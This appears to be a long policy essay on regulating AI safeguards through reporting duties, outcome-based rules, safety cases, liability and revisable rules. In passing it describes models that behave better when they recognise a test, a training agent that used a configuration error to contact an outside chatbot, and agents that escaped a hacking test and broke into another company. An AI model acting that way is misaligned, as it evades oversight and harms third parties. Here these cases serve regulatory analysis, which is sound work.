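Reports from several companies could also help show how many blocked people get help elsewhere, which no single company can measure. If companies gave the regulator coded versions of the phone numbers or payment cards behind the accounts they closed for serious misuse, the regulator could count how many of the same people turned up at another company. The count would miss anyone who switched to an open-weight model or used a new card. Sharing this data would also require strict privacy protection, since some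 of those people will have done nothing wrong.

Companies could report the test results using STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, instead of inventing their own formats. METR (2025) describes work on STREAM and on AEF-1, a standard for the access that outside testers should get.

### Objections to compulsory reports

A company can file every required document on time, and at length, without giving the regulator useful evidence. METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse. METR could find this flaw because it had researchers who understood such surveys. A government that requires reports also needs staff who can read them, or it won't learn from them. It can keep the reports short by requiring only information that might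 change a decision. For instance, a wrongful refusal rate could lead it to weaken its advice on filters, while a ten-page description of the company's safety culture probably wouldn't change anything.

Reporting duties may also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that knows of no weaknesses has none to report. METR has raised this concern, according to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur. The rule should therefore require a minimum amount of testing and penalize companies more for failing to look for weaknesses than for finding and promptly reporting them.

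Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, and Anthropic defended its redactions partly on safety grounds, arguing that faster competitors could make AI development more dangerous. These reasons are weaker for withholding safeguard test results, because a competitor learns very little about how to train a better model from the fact that a filter withstood 90 hours of attack. It might learn more from the filter's design, but the public does not need to see that. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

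Confidential review can cover much of the rest. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by codename. The drawback is that the public has to trust the reviewer. It would be sensible to publish the numbers and give the methods and transcripts only to the regulator and its testers.

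Security is a stronger reason for secrecy, because publishing a jailbreak shows others how to use it. A company can usually report that an attack exists, how long it took to find and how much help the model gave, without explaining how the attack works. It can publish more after fixing the problem. Customers choosing between models, and the regulators responsible for them, have much more to gain from these numbers than criminals do. The numbers might direct criminals to the weakest model, but criminals can also find it by trying different models, and FAR.AI already publishes such a comparison. Giving outside testers unreleased models also creates a risk of theft, so the testers need good security too.

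The burden on small companies depends mostly on fixed costs. A full report that costs $500,000 to produce would take 0.1 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 10 per cent at one that earns $5 million. SB 53's revenue threshold avoids most of this burden. However, a small company can still release a dangerous model, especially as the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls.

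A government could ask small developers for a one-page report and run the expensive tests itself. This would be easiest with open-weight models, since a government institute can download one and attack it without anyone's permission. The institute would not get figures on use or incidents, but the developer doesn't have those either.

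## Rules that set a result and leave the method open

Under a process rule, a regulator can learn that a safeguard performs badly, but the company may be free to report this and carry on as before. An outcome-based rule requires companies to achieve a set result. For example, it might require that no more than 5 per cent of attacks on a chatbot succeed, and let each company decide how to meet that limit.

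This approach is attractive when nobody knows which safeguard works best. Suppose two developers have to meet the 5 per cent limit. The first could do it with a filter for £1 million or with extra safety training for £4 million. For the second, whose model is built differently, the filter would cost £5 million and the training £2 million. If the regulator requires both companies to use the same method, they spend £6 million in total, whichever method it chooses. If it only sets the limit, each company picks its cheaper method and they spend £3 million. The regulator doesn't need to know any of these costs. If an attacker finds a way past the filter, the company has to fix or replace it without waiting for anyone to rewrite the rule.

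These rules work only if the regulator can measure the result. A 5 per cent limit needs a test that everyone accepts, and the test has to measure something close to the harm the regulator cares about.

### When such rules succeed and fail

Legal scholars call this approach performance-based regulation. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, observes that it is almost universally praised, but that the case for it is still "largely theoretical and conjectural" because researchers have produced so little evidence on how it performs. A regulator that adopts it because AI safeguards are unproven therefore has little evidence that this approach works.

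Coglianese wants governments to compare each of these rules with the alternatives instead of avoiding such rules altogether. He also wants them to look closely at enforcement and possible unintended consequences. An outcome-based rule is likely to work if the regulator can check the result cheaply and soon, and if a company can't improve its score without also reducing harm.

Rules that set a result can be hard to enforce when the result takes years to appear, as New Zealand's building code shows. In the early 1990s the country replaced detailed construction rules with a code that required results, such as keeping out the rain. Thousands of new homes leaked and rotted. Inspectors had to judge whether a wall would stay dry for decades, and by the time many walls had leaked, it was often hard to hold anyone accountable.

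An outcome-based rule for AI could take at least four forms:

| Form | What the rule measures | Who measures it | When | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum test score | How well the system resists attack | Outside testers, ideally | Before release and at intervals afterwards | Developers prepare for the test, or retake it until they pass |
| Limit on estimated risk | The estimated probability of a given harm | The developer, with outside checks | Before release | Developers choose favourable assumptions |
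| Safety case | Whether an argument and its evidence are convincing | Reviewers | Before training or release, and after any important change | Reviewers miss a gap in the argument |
| Liability | Harm that has happened, and who caused it | A court | After the harm | Nobody can trace the harm, or the company can't pay for it |

### A minimum test score

A regulator could adopt a test score like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published in July 2026 with its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The standard requires that no known or easily found attack of the types it covers can reliably get a model to help with a cyberattack or with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapon. In its tests, FAR.AI counts an attack as reliable if it works on more than 75 per cent of the dangerous requests in at least one of five areas. FAR.AI recommends several layers of filters, but it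 scores models on whether the attacks work, not on which safeguards they have.

Several developers already use, and have publicly described, defences good enough to pass, so FAR.AI could be confident that the others can pass too. It did not have to decide how much security would be enough, which it considers a much harder problem. The cost of defeating safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between developers, so a legal minimum at this level would require a great deal of some and almost nothing of others.

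A model that fails the standard has weaknesses its developer could have prevented with known methods, but a model that passes is not necessarily secure. FAR.AI points out that the standard covers only misuse and leaves out some kinds of harm and some attacks. The omitted attacks include those that adapt to a model's responses, which can be the most effective against well-defended models.

Even the attacks it covers are too numerous to test individually. FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which it tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 that an expert had put together. If none of the 1,000 random combinations works, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3 per cent on the share of all combinations that do. An attacker needs only one working combination, and that bound still allows for about 300,000 in every 100 million.

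The score also depends on who marks the answers. FAR.AI used an automated judge and compared its verdicts with people's on 600 attempts. The judge missed 23.6 per cent of the successful ones. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, and nobody corrected for it, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and would not count as reliable. The judge wrongly reported a success in only 2.3 per cent of unsuccessful attempts, so its errors mostly favour the developer. That may be acceptable on a public leaderboard, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release might prefer errors that overstate an attack's success.

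Developers can also pass by luck. Suppose a rule allows at most one success in 100 independent attacks, and a filter's true failure rate is 2 per cent, twice the limit. Its chance of passing is 0.98¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹, or about 40 per cent. If the developer can take the test three times and needs to pass only once, that chance rises to 79 per cent. With 1,000 attacks and a maximum of ten successes, the same filter would have only about a 1 per cent chance of passing a single test. A rule that sets a score must therefore also specify the number of attacks in the test and how many times a developer may take it.

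### The Volkswagen diesels

In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had been cheating on emissions tests. The law limited how much nitrogen oxide a car could emit and let manufacturers choose how to meet the limit. The official test ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

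In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), published within weeks of the announcement, Coglianese took the scandal as a warning about performance-based regulation in general. Companies that choose their own method may build a better engine, but they may also find a way to pass the test without building one.

Some AI models, like the cars, behave better when they recognise a test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem in the cars by driving them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A regulator could similarly have testers use ordinary customer accounts to test a model, without telling the company, and compare the results with those of the official test.

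The parallel is weaker on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the car's code. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, and there is no line of code to find. The threat of prosecution would discourage a company from telling its model to behave differently under test. It can't stop a model from learning to do so in training, but it might persuade the company to check for this behaviour and report it.

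Another difference is that attackers look for ways around a chatbot's filter. A car that met the limit both in the laboratory and on the road would keep meeting it until its parts wore out, but a filter can meet its limit one month and fail the next because someone has invented a new attack. Road tests also measured the pollution that the law limited, whereas even unannounced tests of a chatbot would measure only successful attacks, not the harm that follows from them.

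Making tests harder to cheat costs money. Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations* describes how American emissions rules went from steady laboratory tests to varying ones, then to limits that apply in all conditions and monitors that travel with the vehicle. A rule that lets companies choose their method can end up needing a very complicated test. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that often criticises regulation, advises agencies to work out the cost of measurement beforehand and to consider large penalties where cheating is likely. If cheating saves a company £2 million and the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the fine must exceed £20 million to make cheating unprofitable.

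### A limit on estimated risk

A regulator could limit the risk itself instead of requiring a test score. For example, a rule could allow a model to add no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a biological attack. Such a limit is much closer to what the public cares about. It also lets a company count all its safeguards, including ones that are hard to test together, such as identity checks and account monitoring.

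The trouble is that nobody can observe this probability, so the developer has to estimate it. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers: how many people a year seriously try to get help from the model, what share of them get past the safeguards, and what share of those who do then carry out an attack they could not have managed otherwise. With invented ranges:

| Number | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
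| Serious attempts a year | 5 | 50 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1% | 10% |
| Share for whom the help leads to an attack | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected extra attacks a year | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |

Each number is uncertain by a factor of ten, so the answer is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. The limit of 1 in 1,000 falls well inside that range. A developer could therefore comply by choosing convenient assumptions, without lying and without improving its safeguards.

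A regulator can prevent some of this by making every company use the same assumptions for the numbers that don't depend on the company. If it specifies 20 serious attempts a year and a 0.5 per cent chance that help leads to an attack, the safeguards may let through no more than 1 per cent of attempts, because 20 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.001. This turns the risk limit into a minimum test score, which testers can check. It also has all the weaknesses of a test score, but the regulator has at least had to write down why it chose 1 per cent, and it can change the figure if police find 200 serious attempts a year rather than 20.

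The regulator also has to decide whether its limit applies to each company or to all of them together. If ten companies each use their full allowance of 1 in 1,000, the total risk is about 1 in 100. A government that wanted to hold the total at 1 in 1,000 would have to divide that allowance among the companies and decide what to do when an eleventh arrived.

Some companies already promise results of this kind without giving a number. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) said the company would not deploy a model with dangerous abilities until the associated risks were "sufficiently minimized". Nobody outside the company could tell from those words whether it had kept the promise.

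### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. For a chatbot, the main claim might be that releasing it will not give anyone serious help with a biological weapon. The developer would break this into smaller claims, for instance that the filter runs on every product, that skilled testers had enough time to attack it, and that staff will notice and fix a new weakness within a day. The developer would then give evidence for each.

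This form can cover harms that have never happened, and it can combine kinds of evidence that could not be captured in a single score. It also exposes assumptions that a test leaves out. For example, if the argument depends on thieves being unable to copy the model, somebody has to show that the company's security is good enough.

But a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If it depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. An argument based on layers of safeguards can hold even if some claims are false, but the developer has to show that the layers would not fail together.

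OpenAI has moved towards requiring safety cases of itself. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning on the most advanced models. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models develop unexpected properties as they become more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in each argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

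On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the idea to a model's whole life. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So the reviews seem to have some effect on what OpenAI releases, though only OpenAI knows what evidence it found lacking.

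An incident that September shows why a safety case needs to specify what would prove it wrong. OpenAI was relying on isolation to keep models in training off the internet, but on 20 September an agent used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. A safety case that rested only on isolation would have failed, while one that also relied on monitoring would have held up better if a delay of that length was acceptable.

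OpenAI now says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That result is measurable, but it excludes any time that passes before someone gives the order. A regulator who wanted to limit the damage from an escape would do better to cap the total time from the escape to the stop.

The biggest weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is that the company writes the argument, decides what counts as acceptable and judges whether the argument succeeds. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In November the company also started letting four outside organisations assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the law required such an argument, a regulator would make the final judgement and would need staff who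 could find gaps that the developer's own experts had missed.

A company that imposes safety cases on itself may also fall behind competitors that don't. OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before they exceed agreed levels of capability. An enforceable rule would have to specify those levels and how a developer would pass. The proposal settles neither, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

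### Liability after harm

Liability doesn't require testing safeguards beforehand. A company that causes harm pays for it, so it has a reason to look for whatever safeguard prevents the most harm for the money, using knowledge the regulator may not have. A court has to do the measuring afterward, by deciding what happened and who was responsible.

California is now trying this with OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the models had been told to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the state's lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November. The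 suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which broadly means unreasonably interfering with the rights of the general public, and of making deceptive claims about safety.

Bonta's summary of the law is almost purely outcome-based: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." He says the attack was foreseeable and only one of 80 known incidents (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. The court has not yet decided who is right, and it will have to determine what "proper" meant in July 2026, when there was no agreed standard for containing AI agents. The state also wants an order requiring safeguards, so if it wins, a judge may write the kind of prescriptive rule that outcome-based regulation is supposed to avoid.

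The case also shows how much liability depends on tracing the harm. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own tests. If nobody had made that connection, there might have been no one to sue. Tracing will usually be harder when a criminal has used a chatbot, because fraud victims rarely know which model wrote the message or whether the fraudster would have managed without it. If victims can trace only one case in five, a company that pays ordinary damages bears a fifth of the cost of the harm and has correspondingly less reason to prevent it.

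For catastrophes, the main problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth £10 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an expected £500 million of damage a year. But the developer would go bankrupt after the first £10 billion, so the safeguard would reduce its expected loss by only £5 million a year. If the safeguard costs £50 million a year, its expected benefit to society is ten times its cost, but the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

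Governments could make developers carry insurance, which would raise the amount available to pay victims. The insurer would have its own reason to check the safeguards. However, it would have to price a risk that nobody has been able to measure, and no insurer could cover £1 trillion.

### Which harms suit these rules

Outcome-based rules suit harms that are frequent enough to count. Suppose a regulator allows no more than five confirmed cases per million sessions in which someone hijacks an AI shopping agent and steals money. A developer with 10 million sessions a month would expect 50 cases a month at the limit, and chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 15. At twice the limit, it would have about 100 cases, and the regulator would know within a month. Victims would also know they had lost money, so the regulator could check the company's count against complaints to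 banks.

Checking a limit on catastrophes would take far longer. By the 3/n rule, a regulator would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the yearly risk from a developer is below 1 in 1,000, or 300 years if it pooled the records of ten equally safe developers. Nuclear regulators have a similar difficulty, because the accidents they most want to prevent almost never happen. They have to rely on things they can observe more often, such as whether backup equipment starts when tested.

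Escapes from test environments fall in between. If California's figure of 80 incidents is right, escapes are common enough to count, and a regulator could require each developer to reduce them. But a developer could lower its count by monitoring less closely, and nobody knows how many small escapes there are for each one that would do serious damage. A limit on escapes would need outside checks on the monitoring, and meeting it would be only weak evidence that a catastrophe had become less likely.

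For rare and catastrophic harms, a minimum test score can still keep the worst-defended models off the market, but regulators can't tell from it how much risk remains. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* examines another approach, which requires companies to plan how to control their risks and leaves the details to them. In food safety, one of the paper's examples, a factory can't test every meal for bacteria because testing uses up the meal, so such a rule requires the factory to identify the points where contamination could get in and monitor them. A similar rule could require an AI developer to identify each way its model might contribute to a catastrophe, show what would stop it, and let inspectors check that those safeguards are running.

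## Rules built to be revised

Inspectors can check that an AI developer's safeguards are running as planned, but the plan may be wrong about which safeguards work. An adaptive rule includes a procedure for discovering such mistakes and changing the requirement. It has five parts:

- a provisional requirement, which companies must follow for now
- a duty to collect named evidence, so that the review has something new to consider
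- a review date, or a trigger that starts a review early
- a body with the power to amend the rule without new legislation
- a default, which settles what happens to the rule if that body decides nothing.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem behind such rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to control while it is new, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct. For a provisional mandate, that means lowering the chance that a failed rule stays in force (L in the earlier five-year example).

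### Planned adaptation

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that already worked this way. To qualify, a programme had to commit in advance to reconsidering its policy from scratch, and it had to gather new facts systematically for that review. They examined 32 federal initiatives aimed at revising old rules, and only five qualified, though their search was informal and may have missed some.

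Six of the rejected initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. Other agencies changed rules without learning anything new about their effects. The highway safety agency studied how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule.

The most developed of the five programmes deals with air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the research and outside specialists check the summary before policy officials consider a change. For particulate matter (soot and other fine particles), Congress also funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The reviews changed both what the particulate standard measured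 and how much it allowed. The first standard covered all suspended particles. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, the EPA switched to particles under 10 micrometres, and later added limits on those under 2.5.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident and recommends changes. Air safety relies on these investigations instead of fixed review dates. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's advice. The authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of the board's recommendations across all forms of transport.

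In all five programmes, one group assesses the evidence and another decides whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that pressure to adopt this approach came from outside the agencies. They see its main advantage as encouraging research, because researchers have little reason to study a decision that everyone regards as final. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that discussed applying the idea to fields including self-driving cars and synthetic biology.

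### Four tools for changing a rule

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. A delegated technical annex lets a regulator change details, such as a threshold, without changing the law itself. In a regulatory sandbox, a few companies try something under supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. A conditional trigger starts or ends a duty when a stated event happens.

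| Tool | If nobody acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | A useful rule lapses, or legislators renew a useless one without looking at it |
| Technical annex | The old details stay in force | The regulator updates a number when it should replace the measure |
| Sandbox | The trial ends and the usual rules return | The volunteers are more careful than other companies |
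| Conditional trigger | The current duty continues | Nobody measures the condition, or the company that measures it would rather not find it |

A sunset clause sets an end date for a rule but does not require anyone to learn whether the rule worked. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, regardless of the evidence about its effects.

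Annexes are a good place for thresholds that go out of date. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training computation exceeds a threshold, which the European Commission can change. In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers also be able to replace the metric. Raising or lowering a threshold for training computation would still leave out the computation a model uses while it answers.

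A sandbox can produce evidence before a rule applies to everyone, but it usually tests the effect of relaxing a requirement. To measure the effect of a safeguard, the regulator would have to compare companies or users with and without it. A regulator could also usefully combine the tools by trying a safeguard in a sandbox, then requiring it under a sunset clause, with the technical details in an annex and a trigger to bring the review forward.

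### Company safety frameworks as triggers

AI companies' safety frameworks consist mostly of if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards when a condition is met. A company may also promise to pause if it can't provide those safeguards. Such promises are useful to a regulator only if an outsider can tell when the condition has been met and what the company must then do.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 33 per cent for OpenAI and 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young industry, but a company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have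 scored 54 per cent.

The companies were weakest on points that matter a great deal for triggers. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most kept discretion over major steps by using phrases such as "may consider", and it was often unclear who could veto a release.

The scores cover companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. A careful company would score badly if its document was vague, and a company could score well even while breaking the detailed promises it had made. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced.

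Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company said in a securities filing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

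Acting on expected progress gives a company more time to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and a less cautious company could forecast slower progress. A regulator that wanted the extra time could set a lower threshold for observed ability, which testers can measure. It could also require companies to file their forecasts, which it would later compare with what happened.

Companies sometimes accept substantial delays to strengthen a safeguard. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed training a new base model to improve its protection against theft. A legal trigger would matter most for companies that would not choose to wait.

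### Drugs approved on early evidence

American drug regulation has the longest record of approving something provisionally and checking it later. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease because of its effect on a surrogate measure, such as whether tumours shrink. The measure must be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails. An attack success rate is also a surrogate, since a regulator hopes that a lower rate predicts less harm.

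Many of the confirmatory trials run late. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the US health department's inspector general counted 278 accelerated approvals through 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) examined 100 required trials that were finished or due by September 2021. It found that 54 were late and 24 were still unfinished.

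AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Twenty, or 43 per cent, showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. The published version of the study, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, reports that another 19 did not improve survival or quality of life and that seven had no result yet.

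The FDA nevertheless gave regular approval to 29 of the 46, so at least nine got it without showing a clinical benefit. In a larger group, 60 per cent of the conversions to regular approval again relied on surrogate measures. One of the researchers told AACR that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it grants regular approval, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug becomes harder.

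Withdrawal is slow too. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, found that withdrawal took an average of 5.0 years, and at most 10.1, for 23 American cancer approvals that had rested on trials without a control group. But in the study AACR describes, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period.

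Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed up the withdrawal of provisional approvals. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed 167 cancer approvals. By August 2024, 61 per cent had become regular approvals, 19 per cent had been withdrawn and 20 per cent were still provisional. The median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. Companies that start early may differ in other ways, so the early start may not explain the whole gap.

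The leukaemia drug Mylotarg shows how slow the process could be. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* describes how the FDA approved the drug in 2000 and required a trial, but let the manufacturer design it. The trial began in 2004 and stopped early, after it had shown no benefit and some patients had died from the drug's toxicity. The manufacturer withdrew Mylotarg in 2010. In 2017, after new trials, the FDA approved a lower dose that helped patients.

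Provisional approval has still done a lot of good. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that early access gave patients on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life. Three approvals accounted for 68 per cent of that gain, and 17 per cent of the patients received drugs for uses that later lost approval. A scheme like this can be worthwhile even if many of the drugs it approves turn out not to work, but each failure does more harm the longer the approval stays in place.

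Congress tightened the rules in 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) explains. It can also set milestones and use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company does not pursue the trial diligently, and companies must report progress about every 180 days, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists.

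### What this implies for provisional safeguards

A government that provisionally requires an AI safeguard should set up evidence collection before the requirement takes effect. This would also let it compare figures from before and after the safeguard. The rule should name the outcome that counts, such as money lost to fraud. Otherwise, the regulator may use one test score to confirm another, much as the FDA used surrogate measures to convert accelerated drug approvals to regular ones.

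The incentives differ from those in medicine. A drug company profits while its provisional approval lasts, so it may gain by delaying its trial. An AI company that dislikes a safeguard gains by producing poor data if the rule lapses without proof that the safeguard works. If the rule instead continues until someone proves that the safeguard fails, a company that sells filters gains by discouraging research. One solution is to let the rule lapse except for companies that have not supplied their evidence.

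A phased start would produce better evidence. Suppose ten companies must adopt a safeguard, and a lottery decides which five start six months before the others. The regulator can compare the two groups during those months. If fraud falls at the first five and rises at the others, some criminals have probably moved to the second group. A phased start would be irresponsible for a safeguard against catastrophe if the delay left some models without adequate protection.

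### Reviews and the pace of AI

On 20 November 2026, METR estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks. At that pace, the length grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months:

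| Time between reviews | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 3.5 years (the median time allowed for a confirmatory drug trial) | 11.7 | over 3,000 times |
| 5 years (the EPA's review cycle) | 16.7 | about 100,000 times |

Nobody knows whether the pace will last, but if it does, the last two rows show that a review cycle suited to air pollution would be far too slow. NIST took 13 years to reverse its advice on passwords, a much more settled technology than AI.

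Time horizons do not measure danger, and some safeguards depend on them much less than others. Requiring a person to approve payments may be about as useful with next year's agent as with this year's, while a filter may fail as soon as someone finds a new attack. The regulator should therefore review a safeguard more often when the evidence about it changes faster.

A government also can't hold a full public consultation every three months, so staff could check a few numbers each quarter and do a full review once a year, with triggers for anything that can't wait. The triggers have to allow for delay. Suppose testing a model takes one month, making a decision takes two and building the safeguard takes six. In those nine months, the time horizon would double 2.5 times, which is a 5.7-fold increase. If the safeguard has to be ready when models can do 100-hour tasks, the trigger should be set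 at about 18 hours.

### Objections to rules that keep changing

Companies find it hard to plan around a rule that may soon change. McCray and colleagues suggest that some would rather have a badly conceived rule than a changing one, and they ask whether it is fair to require compliance with a rule that the government might soon remove. Ending a rule early also raises the yearly cost of a safeguard. One that costs £6 million to install works out at £1.2 million a year if a company uses it for five years, but £4 million a year if the rule ends after 18 months. Provisional rules are therefore better suited to filters and approval steps, which companies can add and remove cheaply, than to training-data filtering.

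Each review also gives companies another chance to lobby. Companies have more staff and better data than most public-interest groups, and McCray and colleagues speculate that this may lead those groups to avoid reopening rules. Separating the assessment of evidence from the decision helps, because officials then have to ignore unwelcome findings in public. This separation will help less with AI if the assessors depend on the companies for data, so the law should give assessors access to that data.

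A review may never happen. Besides the six unconfirmed promises, McCray and colleagues describe how the EPA fell behind on its five-year reviews and began several only after lawsuits and court orders. American nutrition standards were once reviewed about every five years, but the reviews became irregular as government support declined. A legislature can make a missed review less likely by funding reviews in advance and letting outsiders sue if the regulator misses the date. If both measures fail, the default limits the damage.

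The most serious worry is that reviewers will loosen a rule just as it starts to matter. xAI's draft safety framework set specific capability thresholds. SaferAI's researchers note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and that the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds. They also found that other companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily distinguish such changes from sensible revisions without a record of what changed.

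A government could guard against this by letting the regulator tighten a rule quickly but loosen it only after a published assessment. On its own, this would make rules steadily stricter and recreate lock-in. Emergency changes should therefore expire after, say, six months unless a full review confirms them.

### A specimen clause

The clause below is an invented rule for AI agents that spend money. Its five paragraphs follow the order of the five parts.

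1. From 1 October 2027, a provider whose AI agent can spend a user's money must get the user's approval before the agent pays more than £50 to anyone the user has not paid before.
2. From 1 July 2027, the provider must report each quarter the number of payments its agents make, all confirmed losses to scams, how it found them, and the share of approval requests that users refuse. For the first six months of the requirement, a provider with more than one million users must apply a limit of £200, instead of £50, to a random half of them.
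3. The regulator must complete a review by 1 October 2028. It must start one within 30 days if losses per million payments double from one quarter to the next at two or more providers, or if outside testers make an agent pay without the required approval in more than 5 per cent of attempts.
4. An independent panel must publish its assessment of the evidence before the regulator decides. The regulator may then change the limit, accept a different safeguard that works at least as well, or withdraw the requirement. It must publish its reasons and give providers 60 days' notice.
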